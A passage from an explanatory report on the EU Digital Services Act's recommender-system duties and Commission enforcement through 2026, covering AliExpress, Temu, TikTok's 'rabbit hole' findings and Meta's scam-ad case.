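| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess the risks to society that arise from the service, including the design of its recommenders |
| 35 | Very large platforms | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks |
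| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling |

These rules don't forbid ranking by clicks. A platform could satisfy much of Article 27 by explaining that it shows people what they are likely to click on. Profiling means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour, so Article 38, as reproduced in Prighter's *Article 38 Recommender systems*, seems to allow showing everybody the same list of the most-clicked items. Such a list could be more sensational than the personalised page it replaced.

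Articles 34 and 35 go further because they concern results. They don't cover a typical newspaper homepage, which carries stories the publisher has chosen rather than posts from the public. But any publisher could apply the same idea to its own page by asking whether anyone has checked that the safeguards work.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

By July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces these duties, had fined three companies under the act. Tech Policy Press' *EU turns to online marketplaces after record AliExpress fine* lists €120 million for X and, for two online marketplaces, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. None of the fines was for ranking by engagement, but the marketplace cases dealt with both measurement and human review.

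Vimal (2026) reports in *EU fines Chinese company AliExpress €550m over sale of illegal goods* that AliExpress hadn't properly assessed whether it had enough staff to review suspicious listings. It had also relied on a single indicator that didn't properly measure how well its moderation kept illegal products from customers, according to PPC Land's *EU fines AliExpress 550 million euros over unsafe product failures*. The European Commission's own tests found that the site had recommended or advertised many illegal products before removing them. Counting removals alone would have made these cases look like successes. AliExpress called the decision disproportionate and said it ignored the company's improvements.

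Temu based its risk assessment on general information about online shopping and didn't examine whether its own recommender promoted illegal goods, as Sarah K (2026) explains in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate. In October the European Commission accepted a plan under which Temu will study that question and use "reliable metrics" to judge its safeguards, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026).

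In the case closest to click-maximising ranking, the Commission provisionally found on 6 November 2026 that TikTok's "For You" feed breaks the law by leading people into "rabbit holes", long runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommender. The officials analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and design experts, and deliberately chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules.

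A reviewer who checked those videos one at a time would have approved them all, and so would a language model. The harm comes from the sequence, which nobody sees without looking at one person's feed over time. TikTok has software to break up such sequences, but the Commission considers it ineffective. The Commission also found that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stops working after a while.

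Isola (2026) argues in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that TikTok's evidence for its safeguards has a similar gap. The company supported its risk rating partly with the number of videos it had removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. The safeguard against repetition deals with videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals can't show whether it works. A teenager could watch 100 permitted videos about dieting in a row, and TikTok would remove none of them. Isola adds that TikTok's report doesn't specify how much repetition the company tolerates, and that the company measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, not by their effects.

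Testing a safeguard with a control group means withholding it from some users, who may be harmed as a result. Martin cites a Bloomberg report on Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after TikTok had shown him a stream of videos related to sadness and suicide. An internal review found that he was in a control group of about 10 per cent of users, from whom the company had withheld changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The review's finding doesn't show that the changes would have saved him. A company could reduce the risk of such tests by keeping control groups small and the tests short, and by leaving children out of them.

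The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations more on what people explicitly say they want and less on signals such as viewing time. In September it proposed the KIDS Act, which would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement when they recommend content to children. TikTok can still contest the Commission's findings, and Meta can still contest the provisional findings it received in July about addictive design on Facebook and Instagram.

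Meta faces another set of preliminary findings, dated 3 December, over scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) suggests remedies that include giving human reviewers adequate training and resources. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. According to Meta's documents, its vetting team could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15 per cent of revenue, one-fortieth of the maximum fine. If both percentages cover the same period, a one-in-40 chance of the maximum fine would have an expected cost equal to that limit.
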